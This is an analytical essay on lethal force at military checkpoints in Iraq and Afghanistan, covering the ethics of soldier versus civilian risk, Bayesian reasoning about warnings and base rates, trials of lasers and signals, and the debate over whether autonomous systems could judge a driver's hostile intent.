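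The two sides debated in The New York Review of Books in June 2009. Kasher and Yadlin wrote that minimising harm may require soldiers to accept burdens but not danger to their lives, and noted that Israel had made more than 150,000 warning calls to people in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer answered that some people never leave, because they are old or sick, are caring for someone who is, or have nowhere to go. Finding out whether anyone has stayed usually puts soldiers at risk. According to Bohrer and Osiel, however, Margalit and Walzer exempted soldiers from suicidal risks and from risks that would make the mission almost impossible.

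In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) deny ever calling for "zero risk". They accept the risks of fighting an enemy, but object to additional risks that soldiers take only to spare bystanders. They also complain that Walzer's demand for "some risk" is too vague for a commander to apply to thousands of conscripts. This is a fair practical objection, though their own contrast between "justified" and "excessive" risk is hardly more precise.

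Military necessity can't settle the dispute. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) observes that necessity alone would seem to let soldiers shift almost all of their risk to civilians, because an army needs living soldiers to win. The legal philosopher David Luban, whose view Bohrer and Osiel also describe, is more willing than Margalit and Walzer to give weight to soldiers' lives, but he thinks that in practice protecting civilians must generally come first.

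All of these writers were arguing mainly about bystanders near a real enemy, whereas a driver at a checkpoint is the person the gunner aims at. Kasher's imaginary soldier also has a much weaker complaint there, because his own army put the roadblock in the driver's path. If the army has effective control of the road, Kasher and Yadlin rank the driver's life above the soldier's. They define effective control as established authority and the ability to use it, and they accept that American and allied forces, working with the Afghan government, had it in some areas of Afghanistan. At many checkpoints, their doctrine may therefore demand as much of soldiers as Margalit and Walzer's does.

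Giving soldiers' lives more weight than a driver's would seldom change the answer in quiet places. Where 1 vehicle in 10,000 is an attacker, a flagged lone driver would pass the threshold only if each soldier's life counted more than ten times as much as the driver's. Few people who put soldiers first would weight them that heavily. Weights of two or three matter mostly where the danger is already serious.

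### What the sum leaves out

At the 1 in 11 threshold, soldiers would be allowed to shoot someone who is ten times as likely to be harmless as hostile. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, takes results like this as proof that balancing the harms of each error is the wrong method. In his view, the method does not account for the difference between killing a person and failing to prevent a death, so it permits soldiers to deliberately kill people who are probably civilians. He proposes that, as a minimum, a soldier must reasonably believe that the target is a combatant, whatever is at stake. Above that minimum, the certainty required can vary with the harm each error would cause.

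Haque also limits how far soldiers may protect themselves by endangering others. They must either accept the risk needed to reach the required certainty or hold their fire. They must also take further precautions, unless these would increase their own risk by substantially more than they reduce the risk to civilians.

The sum can account for part of this. If killing a harmless person counts as ten times as bad as letting a soldier die, the threshold for firing on one driver to protect ten soldiers becomes 10 in 20, or one half. But with a hundred soldiers at risk, the weighted sum would permit firing on a 1 in 11 chance that the driver is hostile, while Haque's fixed minimum would not change.

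If "reasonably believe" means at least more likely than not, the minimum would require a gunner who put the chance of a bomb at 40 per cent to let the car reach a crowded barracks. Many people would find that as hard to accept as shooting a man who is probably harmless. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, keeps a minimum but sets it at the preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. It argues that giving killing extra weight above that level counts the same consideration twice, and that this weight matters little anyway when soldiers owe special duties to one another.

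The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *In dubious battle* (2018) that a fixed standard like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt" runs into insurmountable problems, and that decision theory suits an ethics of duties better than its supporters had assumed. In *Duty and Doubt*, he explains that the numbers in the theory only need to express how strongly moral reasons support each outcome, so they can reflect a stronger duty not to harm than to rescue. He rejects one common defence of the sum, that following it produces the best results in the long run, which do not benefit the driver who dies.

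Liability also matters, because a bomber who drives at a checkpoint has made himself liable to be shot, while a tired father who misses a light has not. Soldiers, unlike the father, are lawful targets in war. The law also requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, although states disagree about how much doubt is enough. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* criticises the usual view of the required certainty as a single threshold.

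Using the base rate can also be unfair to the person being judged, because the rate depends on what other people do. If gunners follow it, they will shoot a driver in a street with many bombings on weaker evidence than they would need to shoot the same man driving the same way across town. People in the dangerous street already live with the bombs, and they would also have more to fear from the soldiers. Adding up deaths makes this look correct, because the total doesn't show who bears the risk.

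The arithmetic is still useful. For most flagged cars on most roads, it shows that soldiers should hold fire even if every life counts equally and killing is no worse than letting die. Adding a stronger duty not to kill can only strengthen the case for restraint.

### Better accuracy and enemies who adapt

When attackers are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few attackers. The table uses the same invented street, with 100 attackers among a million vehicles.

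| Judge | Attackers missed | Harmless vehicles flagged | Attackers as share of flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: catches 99%, flags 1% of the harmless | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Catches every attacker | 0 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Flags 0.1% of the harmless | 1 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Flags 0.01% of the harmless | 1 | 100 | 50% |
| Original judge, but stricter | 6 | 1,000 | 9% |

Catching the last attacker would save ten soldiers and leave the flags as unreliable as before. If soldiers fired at every flagged car, cutting false alarms to a tenth would spare about 9,000 harmless drivers, and it would bring the flags close to the 1 in 11 threshold. The judge in the last row is no better than the original one at telling attackers from harmless drivers, but demands more evidence before flagging a car. That spares the same 9,000 drivers but misses five more attackers, who kill fifty soldiers. The trade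 spares far more people than it loses, but an army that counts only its own dead may reject it.

These calculations hold only if attackers keep behaving as they did when the signs were measured, and attackers who know what soldiers look for will behave differently. Weeks after the invasion of Iraq, the Catholic magazine America (2003) described Iraqi irregulars who dressed as civilians and attacked under white flags. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* notes that as armies get better at seeing through the confusion of battle, their enemies find ways to defeat those methods, "some quite simple".

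Chiarelli's advice to count the people in a car stops working if bombers adapt to it. Suppose that 5 per cent of bombers carry a passenger, compared with half of ordinary drivers. Seeing a passenger then cuts the odds of an attack to a tenth of what they were. Once bombers learn this and bring passengers as often as everyone else, a passenger no longer changes the odds, and a gunner who still trusts the sign will underestimate them tenfold. He may then start to fear families as well, which puts harmless cars with children in them at greater risk.

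Attackers also learn the rules faster than ordinary drivers, because they have a reason to watch a checkpoint for days. A bomber can find out where the alert line is and slow down in time, while an ordinary driver may never know there is one. Attackers can fool software that looks for fixed signs, just as they can fool a gunner who relies on them. The signs that stay useful longest are the ones that are hard to fake. A bomber can easily repaint a car or bring a passenger, but it is harder to hide half a tonne of explosives from a scale. Soldiers can benefit even when a bomber adapts, because having to slow down and stop at an outer barrier to look harmless keeps him farther from his target and gives them more time to look.

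## Whether warnings reveal a driver's intent

A gunner suspicious of an approaching car can wave, shine a light or fire to one side, then watch whether the car slows down. In a 2008 article in the journal The Army Lawyer, Lieutenant Colonel Randall Bagwell, a former chief of operational law for the coalition in Iraq, traced how US troops came to use warnings this way.

### From limiting force to finding out intent

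The older steps suited peacekeeping and riot control. In Bagwell's textbook example, a squad stands between two ethnic groups while an angry crowd shouts and throws rocks. The soldiers can see who is threatening them, so they only have to decide how much force to use.

Those steps don't help a gunner who doesn't know whether a driver is a threat. This was the main difficulty in Iraq, because insurgents looked like everyone else. After many civilian deaths in the spring and summer of 2005, the corps headquarters in Baghdad told troops to use the steps to identify threats. Instructors still taught soldiers to begin the steps only once they had seen a hostile act or hostile intent, but under the soldiers' rules card, they were supposed to use the steps to find out whether either existed. Some trainers added the terms "perceived" and "overt" hostile intent, so soldiers had to distinguish three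 kinds.

Bagwell wanted to separate the two uses and call the newer one the threat assessment process. In this process, a soldier gets the driver's attention, tells him what to do, and then decides whether the driver is a threat. The soldier can begin as soon as a car comes close enough to make him even slightly uneasy, because waving a flag hurts nobody. He can use the signals in any order. Bagwell feared that the word "escalation" made soldiers think each measure had to fail before they could try the next.

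He blamed failed communication for many cases in which soldiers mistook civilians for attackers. He wrote that disobedience is a significant sign of hostile intent "if the potential threat understands the commands". The condition is right, but a gunner can rarely check it, because he cannot tell from 100 metres away whether a driver has understood a warning light.

Bagwell also thought that failing to get a driver's attention gave the soldier important information, though not proof. But this failure is poor evidence of hostility, because a bomber is probably watching the soldiers closely. A driver who has not noticed them is, if anything, more likely to be harmless.

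### What an ignored warning is worth

A warning works as a test of intent only if harmless people notice it, understand it and have time to obey. On the invented street described earlier, the flagged vehicles include 99 attackers and 9,999 harmless drivers, so each driver has about a 1 per cent chance of being an attacker. The real odds in Iraq may have been similar. A senior intelligence source told Macdonald that there were about 4,000 escalation-of-force incidents in 2005 and that fewer than 2 per cent involved an actual threat, though nobody confirmed those figures.

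Suppose the gunner warns every flagged driver, and 95 per cent of attackers and 5 per cent of harmless drivers ignore him. That leaves 94 attackers and 500 harmless drivers who keep going. An attacker is 19 times as likely as a harmless driver to ignore the warning (a likelihood ratio of 19), so the chance that a driver who keeps going is an attacker rises from 1 per cent to about 16 per cent.

The 5 per cent figure is optimistic, however, because the gunner flagged many of these drivers for having already missed something, such as a sign or a line of cones, and whatever made them miss it may make them miss the warning too. If half of the harmless drivers ignore the warning, 5,000 of them remain alongside the 94 attackers. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.9, and the chance of an attack is only about 2 per cent.

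More warnings widen the gap between the two cases. In the table, "fresh chance" means that 5 per cent of the remaining harmless drivers miss each warning, whatever they missed before. "Same cause" means that half of the harmless drivers have a problem that no warning can overcome, while the others stop at the first warning.

| Warnings ignored | Attackers left | Harmless drivers left (fresh chance) | Chance of an attack | Harmless drivers left (same cause) | Chance of an attack |
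|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| One | 94 | 500 | 16% | 5,000 | 2% |
| Two | 89 | 25 | 78% | 5,000 | 2% |
| Three | 85 | 1 | 99% | 5,000 | 2% |

A gunner whose three warnings have gone unheeded may feel almost certain that the driver is a bomber. That confidence is justified if each warning gave an innocent driver a separate chance to respond. But if a single cause made all three fail, the gunner knows hardly more than he did before the first, and he can't tell which is the case by looking at the car.

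The difference can determine whether firing is justified. In this example, one ignored warning meets the 1 in 11 threshold for firing at a lone driver only if about 9 per cent or fewer of harmless drivers ignore it.

### Why harmless drivers do not stop

An Army lawyer described to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic the inference that a driver who ignores a warning shot is hostile. This inference depends on several assumptions, and small failures in each add up. If four in five harmless drivers notice a warning, four in five of those understand it, and four in five of those have enough time and working brakes, only 51 per cent will stop. For 95 per cent to stop, each step would have to succeed more than 98 per cent of the time.

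Soldiers, investigators and journalists have recorded many innocent reasons why drivers didn't stop. Grouping these reasons by the step that failed shows when another warning might help.

| What goes wrong | Recorded reasons | Would another warning help? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver does not notice | Loud radio, open window, phone call, no glasses, poor sight, deafness, drink, a dark and unmarked position | Only if he can see or hear it better than the last one |
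| The driver notices but does not understand | First encounter with a checkpoint, orders in English, warning shots that sound like an attack | Not if it is equally unclear |
| The driver understands but cannot stop | Bad brakes, too little road | No |
| The driver understands but keeps going | A woman in labour or a sick relative in the car | Perhaps |

Several of these reasons can occur together. Human Rights Watch (2003) described two cars that approached a US checkpoint during a power outage, when darkness hid it from both drivers. The first car arrived at high speed with three young men inside and music blaring. A witness told Human Rights Watch that soldiers yelled and fired warning shots at the car before they killed its driver, who may not have heard the shouting over his music. The second driver, an Iraqi father, could see no signs, lights or soldiers and did not know that he was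 supposed to stop. The soldiers killed him and three of his children, the youngest of them eight years old.

*War and Occupation in Iraq*, a report by Global Policy Forum, an advocacy group critical of the occupation, describes a warning that failed in Basra in August 2003. British soldiers at a temporary checkpoint shouted "stop" in English at Walid Fayay Mazban, who was driving his family home after dark. He knew no English and may not have heard them. When he drove through, they shot him from behind.

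One cause can make several warnings fail. In 2008, US soldiers in north-western Iraq killed an elderly truck driver who had cataracts. To notice any signal before the warning shots, he had to see it or hear a voice from inside his moving truck. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, he tried to stop when he realised he was under fire, but his brakes were poor.

Even a driver who deliberately disobeys may not be hostile. Al Jazeera's analysis of the leaked logs, which IslamWeb reprinted, found at least half a dozen incidents in which men were taking pregnant wives or other relatives to hospital. In Ramadi in May 2005, troops wounded the driver and front passenger of a car with a woman in labour in the back. She gave birth at a US aid post. A year later, soldiers at a checkpoint killed Nahiba Jassim and her cousin on the way to the maternity hospital in Samarra. Some of these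 drivers may have missed the warnings, and others may have seen them and decided not to lose time. A warning can at best show whether a driver is willing to stop, and a driver with no hostile intent may refuse because of an emergency.

### Five seconds at 50 miles an hour

A car at 50 miles an hour covers 112 metres in five seconds. Suppose a gunner signals when the car is that far away, and the surprised driver needs a second and a half to notice the signal and work out what it means. The car travels 34 metres before he touches the brake. Hard braking on a dry road takes another 38 metres and about 3.4 seconds, so he stops 40 metres from the gunner, 4.9 seconds after the signal. If rain doubles his braking distance, he stops about two metres away.

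A driver who obeys a warning still comes towards the gunner at full speed for the first second and a half after it, as a bomber would. If the gunner waves, shines a light and fires a warning shot within that time, he may think the driver has ignored three warnings when the driver hasn't yet had time to respond to any of them. The gunner at the Baghdad roadblock where Nicola Calipari died had at most three seconds before he opened fire.

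The gunner also has to decide before the car arrives. If he must decide when it is 50 metres away, the driver who needed a second and a half to react will have slowed to about 25 miles an hour by then. A driver who takes one second longer to react will have been braking for only 0.3 seconds and will still be doing about 46, which looks to the gunner like a refusal to stop.

Bagwell wrote in The Army Lawyer that "distance equals time". Soldiers can get more time by giving the first signal when a car is farther away or by slowing traffic before it reaches them. A car at 20 miles an hour takes twelve and a half seconds to cover the same 112 metres, and it can stop within a few metres once the driver brakes. Bagwell argued that good tactics would prevent most disputes about the rules of engagement, because soldiers who run out of time often feel they must treat a driver as a threat.

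### Trials of lasers and lights

In 2006, US commanders hoped that green lasers would get drivers' attention without gunfire. The Army's Target Behavioral Response Laboratory in New Jersey later tested how people react to the lasers. *Tactical Checkpoint* (Mezzacappa, Sheridan and colleagues, 2010) reported four daylight experiments with 30 drivers on a test track.

In one experiment, researchers shone a green laser or a red, green or white lamp for a second or slightly longer as each car approached a point where the track split into three lanes. They had not explained the lights to the drivers. Nobody stopped, and most drivers simply carried on.

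If harmless drivers all ignore a signal, a driver who ignores it is no more likely to be an attacker than he was before. The real failure rate for an unexplained laser may be lower than 100 per cent. Thirty drivers are too few to rule out that as many as one in ten would stop, the flashes were brief, and people on a test track faced no soldiers and had no reason to expect danger. But if drivers on real roads respond similarly, an unexplained laser is almost useless for judging intent.

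Drivers responded very differently once they knew what a signal meant. In *Effects of Lasers on Driving*, Cooke, Mezzacappa and colleagues (2010) told drivers to stop when they saw a green laser. In the daytime trials, the drivers stopped every time. Ignoring the laser would therefore have been strong evidence that something was wrong. But only a dozen people took part in those trials, so the results can't exclude a failure rate of one in five. The participants also knew that a laser was coming and had little else to think about.

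The earlier drivers had done worse with the laser in bright light, even after the researchers explained the signals, and found it harder to see than an ordinary lamp. Short, Mezzacappa and colleagues (2009) reported in *Results from Experimentation on Driver Behavior at Controlled Entry Points* that compliance with the laser reached 100% only when the light was below 14,800 lux, roughly the level on a bright day out of direct sun. Those drivers had to remember a different instruction for each colour and saw the laser for only 1.4 seconds, whereas Cooke's drivers had one signal to learn and the laser stayed on until they stopped. A signal probably works best when it has one meaning and the gunner holds it on the car for several seconds.

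Repetition also helped in one of the experiments, where more drivers complied with spoken instructions such as "Stop!" or "Left!" the second time than the first. This is some evidence that a second warning can give harmless people another chance to comply. However, these drivers could all hear, understood English and had working brakes, so the researchers had already removed most of the problems that would prevent a driver from complying however many warnings were given.

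None of the devices could force a daytime driver to stop. Mezzacappa and colleagues tried a dazzling laser, a bright white light and paintballs on the windscreen as drivers entered a winding course, and nobody stopped or even hesitated. Drivers took longer the more paintballs hit the windscreen, so the researchers recommended more work on blocking drivers' view. Blocking the view might stop a bomber, but it would also make a harmless driver less able to follow instructions. In Cooke and colleagues' trials, lasers slowed drivers only in near darkness, below 5 lux.

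Distance also limits the use of lasers. The dazzler in the 2010 experiments was safe for drivers' eyes only beyond 47 metres, which a car at 50 miles an hour covers in about two seconds. Cooke and colleagues also found that soldiers should expect even a driver who is waiting for the signal to take at least half a second to react. They concluded that troops could signal with lasers at any hour but that "extensive public awareness is needed".

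### Signs, barriers, warning shots and public education

Signs and barriers address several of the innocent reasons. Bagwell listed signs, lights and barriers among the most effective ways to communicate at a checkpoint. A sign in Arabic placed well before the soldiers gives a driver time to understand it, and a light lets him read it at night. A barrier can slow him even if he doesn't understand the sign. It also slows a bomber, so soldiers gain time without first having to judge who is in the car. Stars and Stripes reported that Colonel Brian Jones, a brigade commander in Iraq, asked for sawhorses, cones, signs and spike mats to block the road well ahead of his vehicles.

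These remedies are cheap, but troops did not always use them. Global Policy Forum says commanders adopted many of the improvements human rights groups proposed, but soldiers rarely put them into practice. Convoys have fewer options because they can't place a sign or barrier ahead of every car they meet. Many US vehicles carried a sign telling drivers to stay back 100 metres. Bagwell judged the sign ineffective in some areas and unrealistic in Baghdad's traffic, and it did not help drivers approaching from the front or side.

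Shouting works poorly when soldiers don't speak the driver's language. "Most kids can't speak Arabic," Chiarelli said of his own soldiers. Warning shots are louder, but drivers sometimes mistake them for an attack and speed up to escape, according to human rights experts cited by Global Policy Forum. A harmless driver who speeds up looks more like a bomber than he did before the warning, which makes warning shots worse than a signal that drivers merely miss.

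Warning shots can also hit people. In September 2007, a gunner in Baghdad fired one at a car that had come too close to his patrol, and the bullet ricocheted and hit a nine-year-old girl. Bagwell insisted that threat assessment involves no force, yet he included warning shots among the ways convoys communicated with drivers. A US military police spokesman said in 2006 that soldiers were using them "way too often". But the elderly driver in north-western Iraq reacted to the shots after missing every other signal, so banning them would remove a signal that some drivers notice when they have missed the others.

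Teaching the public what these signals mean could make them all more informative, as the difference between the laser trials suggests. In early 2006 the US command was working with Iraq's Interior Ministry on a long-delayed media campaign about how to behave near convoys and checkpoints. Bombers would learn the signals too, and some would obey them to get closer. If only half of the attackers in the invented example ignored the warning, along with 5 per cent of harmless drivers, the chance that a driver who ignored it was an attacker would rise to 9 per cent instead of 16. The warning would still distinguish attackers from harmless drivers better than one ignored by 95 per cent of attackers and half of harmless drivers.

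### The fall in deaths in 2006

The military reported a large improvement as these measures spread. According to the briefing document that Macdonald saw, civilian deaths averaged seven a week in 2005, had already fallen to four a week by January 2006, and were down to one a week by June. In the week of 11 to 17 June, there were about 50 incidents and one injury.

Al Jazeera disputed this. It counted 73 civilian deaths in the leaked logs for the five months before the June claim, or about 3.5 a week, and called that more than three times the official figure. But it compared a five-month average with the rate at the end of a decline. A steady fall from four deaths a week to one would have produced about 54 deaths in five months. The command's eight-week count, released in March 2006, also found about four deaths a week. If the rate stayed there until mid-March and then fell steadily to one,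 the expected total is close to 70. The logs therefore give little reason to doubt the decline, though they may show some undercounting.

The logs cast doubt on whether the rate stayed so low. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found 320 more civilian deaths in these incidents from May 2006 to the end of 2009, or about 1.7 a week. The same logs record nearly 300 civilian deaths in 2005, or between five and six a week. The weekly rate therefore fell by about 70 per cent, compared with 86 per cent in the military's figures.

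Deaths fell more sharply than incidents at first, so fewer alarms alone would not explain the early improvement. In the eight-week count there were about 70 incidents and four deaths a week, or one death for every 18 incidents. By June there were about 50 incidents and one death a week. Soldiers seem to have become less likely to kill the drivers who alarmed them. But units under orders to report more carefully might also have started recording minor incidents they used to ignore, which would lower the share ending in death even if soldiers shot just as often.

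The cause of the fall in deaths is harder to establish. Bagwell credited the escalation procedures that the corps issued in 2005, and argued that soldiers who used them found that most civilians posed no threat. Fellow officers gave Chiarelli much of the credit, but he took up his post only in January 2006. Starting that April, he had commanders investigate all serious casualties. Around the same time, soldiers received lasers and new training, including videos explaining that an erratic driver might be a distracted mother with a car full of children. The military was also telling Iraqis more about checkpoint procedures. Comparing deaths before and after cannot separate the effects of these measures.

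It cannot separate them from other changes either. Iraqi drivers may have learned from experience to keep away from convoys. The numbers of patrols, vehicles on the road and bombings can all change within a few months. Commanders also acted after an unusually bad period, which tends to be followed by a better one even if nobody does anything. In later years, the handover of checkpoints to Iraqi forces also lowered the American counts.

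Some of the measures may have worked only together. The trials suggest that lasers would have achieved little without public education, so it made sense to introduce both at once. Chiarelli also said he was not trying to change the rules of engagement. If his account is right, deaths fell while the legal test for firing stayed the same, which supports the view that practical changes can save lives without a new definition of hostile intent.

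The command could have run a fairer test by choosing at random which units got lasers first and comparing their shootings with those of units still waiting. It could also have started the public education campaign in some districts before others, to separate its effect from that of the lasers. RAND has since developed a method for evaluating such equipment, though not a checkpoint trial. Romita Grocholski, Savitz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Effectively Assess the Impact of Non-Lethal Weapons as Intermediate*, recommended tracing how soldiers' use of a device leads to immediate results and wider goals, and using data on its impact "once those become available". RAND's *Evaluating the Use of Non-Lethal Weapons in Operational Environments* acknowledges that measuring this impact is a challenge. For warnings at checkpoints, the most useful data would be a count of all the drivers who received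 each signal, including the harmless ones who obeyed it.

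## Arguments for and against machine judgement of intent

A gunner at a barrier risks his life if he waits to see whether a driver has understood a warning, whereas a robot would risk only damage to itself. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, relied heavily on that difference when he argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that armed robots could one day treat civilians better than soldiers do.

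### Arkin's argument

Arkin's argument runs roughly as follows:

- Soldiers make mistakes and commit crimes partly because they are afraid or angry, or because they see what they expect to see.
- A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire when the evidence is poor.
- A robot can have better sensors than a person and can combine information from more sources before it fires.
- A robot could therefore kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do, even if it still made mistakes.

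In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin wrote that robots could outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily". His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he listed telling fighters from civilians among the unsolved problems. He did not propose such robots for the counterinsurgency wars of the time, where most of the recorded checkpoint shootings happened. He wanted them only in narrow situations alongside soldiers, and supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

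His evidence about fear and anger comes mainly from a 2006 survey of US soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a civilian or damaged property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. But this is deliberate mistreatment, and a gunner who mistakes a father for a bomber may be neither angry nor cruel. The survey also found that 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. This is more relevant to checkpoints, because a gunner who believes it will need little evidence before he fires. Fear probably matters too, although in the virtual-reality experiment with US soldiers, the threat of an electric shock made no measurable difference to how many friendly figures they shot.

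Arkin wrote that robots "need not be vulnerable" to the human error of seeing what one expects to see. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. His claim is true only if nobody builds such expectations into the software. In the leaked Iraq logs, the unit that fired usually decided whether to label the dead as insurgents. Even without fear, software trained on those labels would learn the soldiers' assumptions.

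### A machine with no life to protect

A robot has no life to protect. This matters most in judging hostile intent, because the danger to soldiers is what justifies shooting a driver who may well be harmless. If a bomb would kill ten soldiers and every life counts equally, a 1 in 11 chance of an attack is enough to justify firing at a lone driver. When only a robot is at risk, nobody needs to fire in self-defence, so the robot can let the car come right up to the barrier and find out what the driver wants.

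But a robot can provide this benefit without judging anyone's intent. An unarmed robot with a camera and a loudspeaker, operated by a soldier from a safe distance, would be enough. Arkin's premise therefore supports moving people out of danger much more strongly than it supports letting software decide whom to shoot.

Drone crews already make such decisions from safety, and their record suggests that safety alone doesn't make people careful judges. Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2018 CNA study of human control over autonomous weapons, reported that drone strikes in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by manned aircraft. He blamed a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing, and careless procedures that soldiers had adopted because they trusted the drones' sensors and precision. The comparison covers only one period of one war, and drones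 may have flown riskier missions.

People often operate the machine. In February 2010, a Predator drone crew watched a group of vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for about three and a half hours. The crew had plenty of time and was in no danger, but they thought they were protecting a US team on the ground that was expecting an attack. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the team. Analysts watching the video told the crew that children were present, but the team was never told. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties.

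A robot that guards a crowded barracks has the same problem, since ten soldiers may die if it waits too long. Putting the robot some distance in front of the soldiers gives it more time. If it stands 200 metres ahead of them, a car that passes it at 50 miles an hour takes about nine seconds to reach them.

How readily a robot fires also depends on whoever sets its firing threshold. The soldiers who shot Ali Salem Gaber in his parked truck had orders to err on the side of their own safety, and a frightened commander could apply the same rule to a robot by setting its threshold low. Investigators could at least check that setting afterwards, which they can't do with a gunner's state of mind.

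Arkin assumed that an officer would sacrifice a robot "without reservation", which is more likely if the robot is cheap. If a commander thinks losing the robot is half as bad as a death, firing at a lone driver requires a 67 per cent chance of an attack, but only 33 per cent if he thinks the loss is twice as bad as a death. The rules might permit such fire, because the US definition of hostile intent also covers threats to property that the US has designated for protection. Insurgents could also put pressure on him to fire by destroying one robot after another once they learned that none would shoot back.

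### Lewis's case from the casualty reviews

Lewis began with how soldiers had killed civilians and asked which of those mistakes software could prevent. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) drew on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents in several wars. They divided misidentification into two kinds. In the first, a civilian looks or behaves like a threat. In the second, soldiers have correct information about an enemy but attach it to the wrong person, as when a drone crew loses track of a suspect's car and follows another. Checkpoint deaths were mostly of the first kind. In Iraq, troops tended to fire at apparent threats from much farther away than self-defence required, which suggests that many had time to wait.

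The two researchers proposed software that would warn an operator when:

- someone new enters the target area;
- the scene has changed since planners estimated the risk to civilians;
- the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew was following;
- a red cross, red crescent or other protective symbol is visible.

They also suggested that software could pause an attack when it detected such a risk. Their examples of useful delay involved soldiers rather than software. In one, a helicopter crew suspected two people of planting a bomb in a road, moved for a better view, and saw that they were children. In another, a soldier at a checkpoint noticed that the air was hazy and fired a second warning flare instead of shooting, and the driver stopped.

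Lewis and Ilachinski thought such tools might have prevented the drone strike on Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul. An alert about people entering the area could have given the commanders a reason to look again. The military checked only for places linked to the enemy. A record of civilian sites could have shown that one of Ahmadi's stops was an aid organisation's office. If the Israeli army's account of the Rafah shootings is true, an alert about protective symbols might have helped there too.

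These suggestions are plausible but untested, and they suit air strikes better than checkpoints. A drone crew may have hours of clear video, but a camera facing headlights at night may show little more than the gunner can see. For checkpoints, the researchers recommended installing signs and rumble strips and telling local people about the procedures. They noted that some drivers had taken the soldiers' green lasers as a signal to go. Better recognition software would not have corrected that misunderstanding.

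Lewis's case also depends on armies wanting such tools. He and Ilachinski found no military seeking equipment mainly to protect civilians, and concluded that what remained was "a matter of will". Armies bought precision weapons, for example, to hit targets, although the weapons sometimes spare civilians too.

Armies could eventually face legal pressure to use AI. Attackers must take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons, so Lewis argued in 2018 that states might have a duty to use autonomous weapons if these proved safer for civilians than human soldiers are. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2025) cites a related view, that the duty of constant care for civilians includes trying to use AI to inform the people who plan attacks. That duty would not require letting software fire. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, goes further in *An Operational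 Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that well-designed autonomous weapons would make the use of force more ethical and that a ban would be counterproductive.

### Whether judging intent takes human understanding

Human Rights Watch and the British roboticist Noel Sharkey have long argued that software can't judge intent because it doesn't understand people. Human Rights Watch gave the example of a mother who runs towards a soldier, shouting at her children to stop playing with toy guns. A soldier may recognise her fear, while a machine may register only two armed figures and someone running. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, similarly says that the signs that someone is surrendering, injured or taking part in the fighting are "highly contextual" and extremely hard for a machine to recognise.

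Soldiers in a foreign country often lack this understanding too. US soldiers in Afghanistan once mistook girls cutting grass for armed men, partly because they knew the local custom of wearing headscarves and saw none. The girls had taken theirs off to carry the grass. At a UN meeting in 2017, someone objected that an autonomous weapon would not notice that an apparent attacker was mentally ill. Lewis answered that US soldiers in Afghanistan had several times killed people who seemed to be a threat but turned out to be mentally ill or impaired.

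But human understanding also saved lives. In Uruzgan, the helicopter crews stopped shooting when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear. The objection is right that social understanding matters, but it relies on comparing machines with soldiers who know the place and its people, and many soldiers lack that knowledge.

Recent AI models have also weakened the premise that software has no such understanding. When Human Rights Watch first made the argument in 2012, image software mostly matched shapes and movements. Current models can describe a scene, suggest why a woman might be running towards a soldier, and talk to a driver in Arabic, which most of Chiarelli's soldiers could not do. Only testing can show whether they judge such scenes reliably enough. A model may list ten innocent reasons why a car has not slowed down but be unable to tell which, if any,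 is true.

Understanding helps most when there is something to interpret, such as a face, a gesture or a reply. Lozano could see only a pair of headlights, 140 metres away at night. A local gunner would have known more about Baghdad's drivers, but not much more about this one.

### Whether accurate killing can still be wrong

The philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow argue that it would be wrong to let software kill drivers even if it judged them better than any soldier. Asaro holds that a decision to take a life requires a human to consider the particular case. Sparrow argues that people owe some respect even to their enemies in war, and that a machine cannot show it. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that autonomous weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

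Soldiers do not give drivers much consideration either. Lozano knew nothing about the people in the Corolla. Asaro and Sparrow could reply that a soldier can at least recognise a person and stop, as the crews in Uruzgan did. Designers could program a weapon to stop when it detects women or children, but on this view it would still not be responding to them as people.

This position could lead to more deaths. If soldiers at a group of checkpoints would kill 30 harmless drivers in a year and software would kill 10, rejecting the software on grounds of dignity means accepting 20 more deaths. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom CNA cites, see no moral dilemma in using autonomous weapons that put civilians at less risk than soldiers would. Most drivers would probably choose the lower risk for their own families. Dignity is harder to accept as a reason for letting many more people die, but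 it can still be a good reason to refuse a machine that is only slightly more accurate than soldiers, or whose accuracy nobody has established.

### One flaw in every copy

Every copy of a program has the same flaws, whereas soldiers' habits differ. Suppose that 200 checkpoints each see 1,000 cars a day, and that 1 per cent of cars have some harmless feature that could look like a sign of a bomb. If only one checkpoint's gunner misreads that feature, he will wrongly suspect 10 drivers a day. If all 200 checkpoints use software that misreads it, the software will wrongly flag 2,000 a day.

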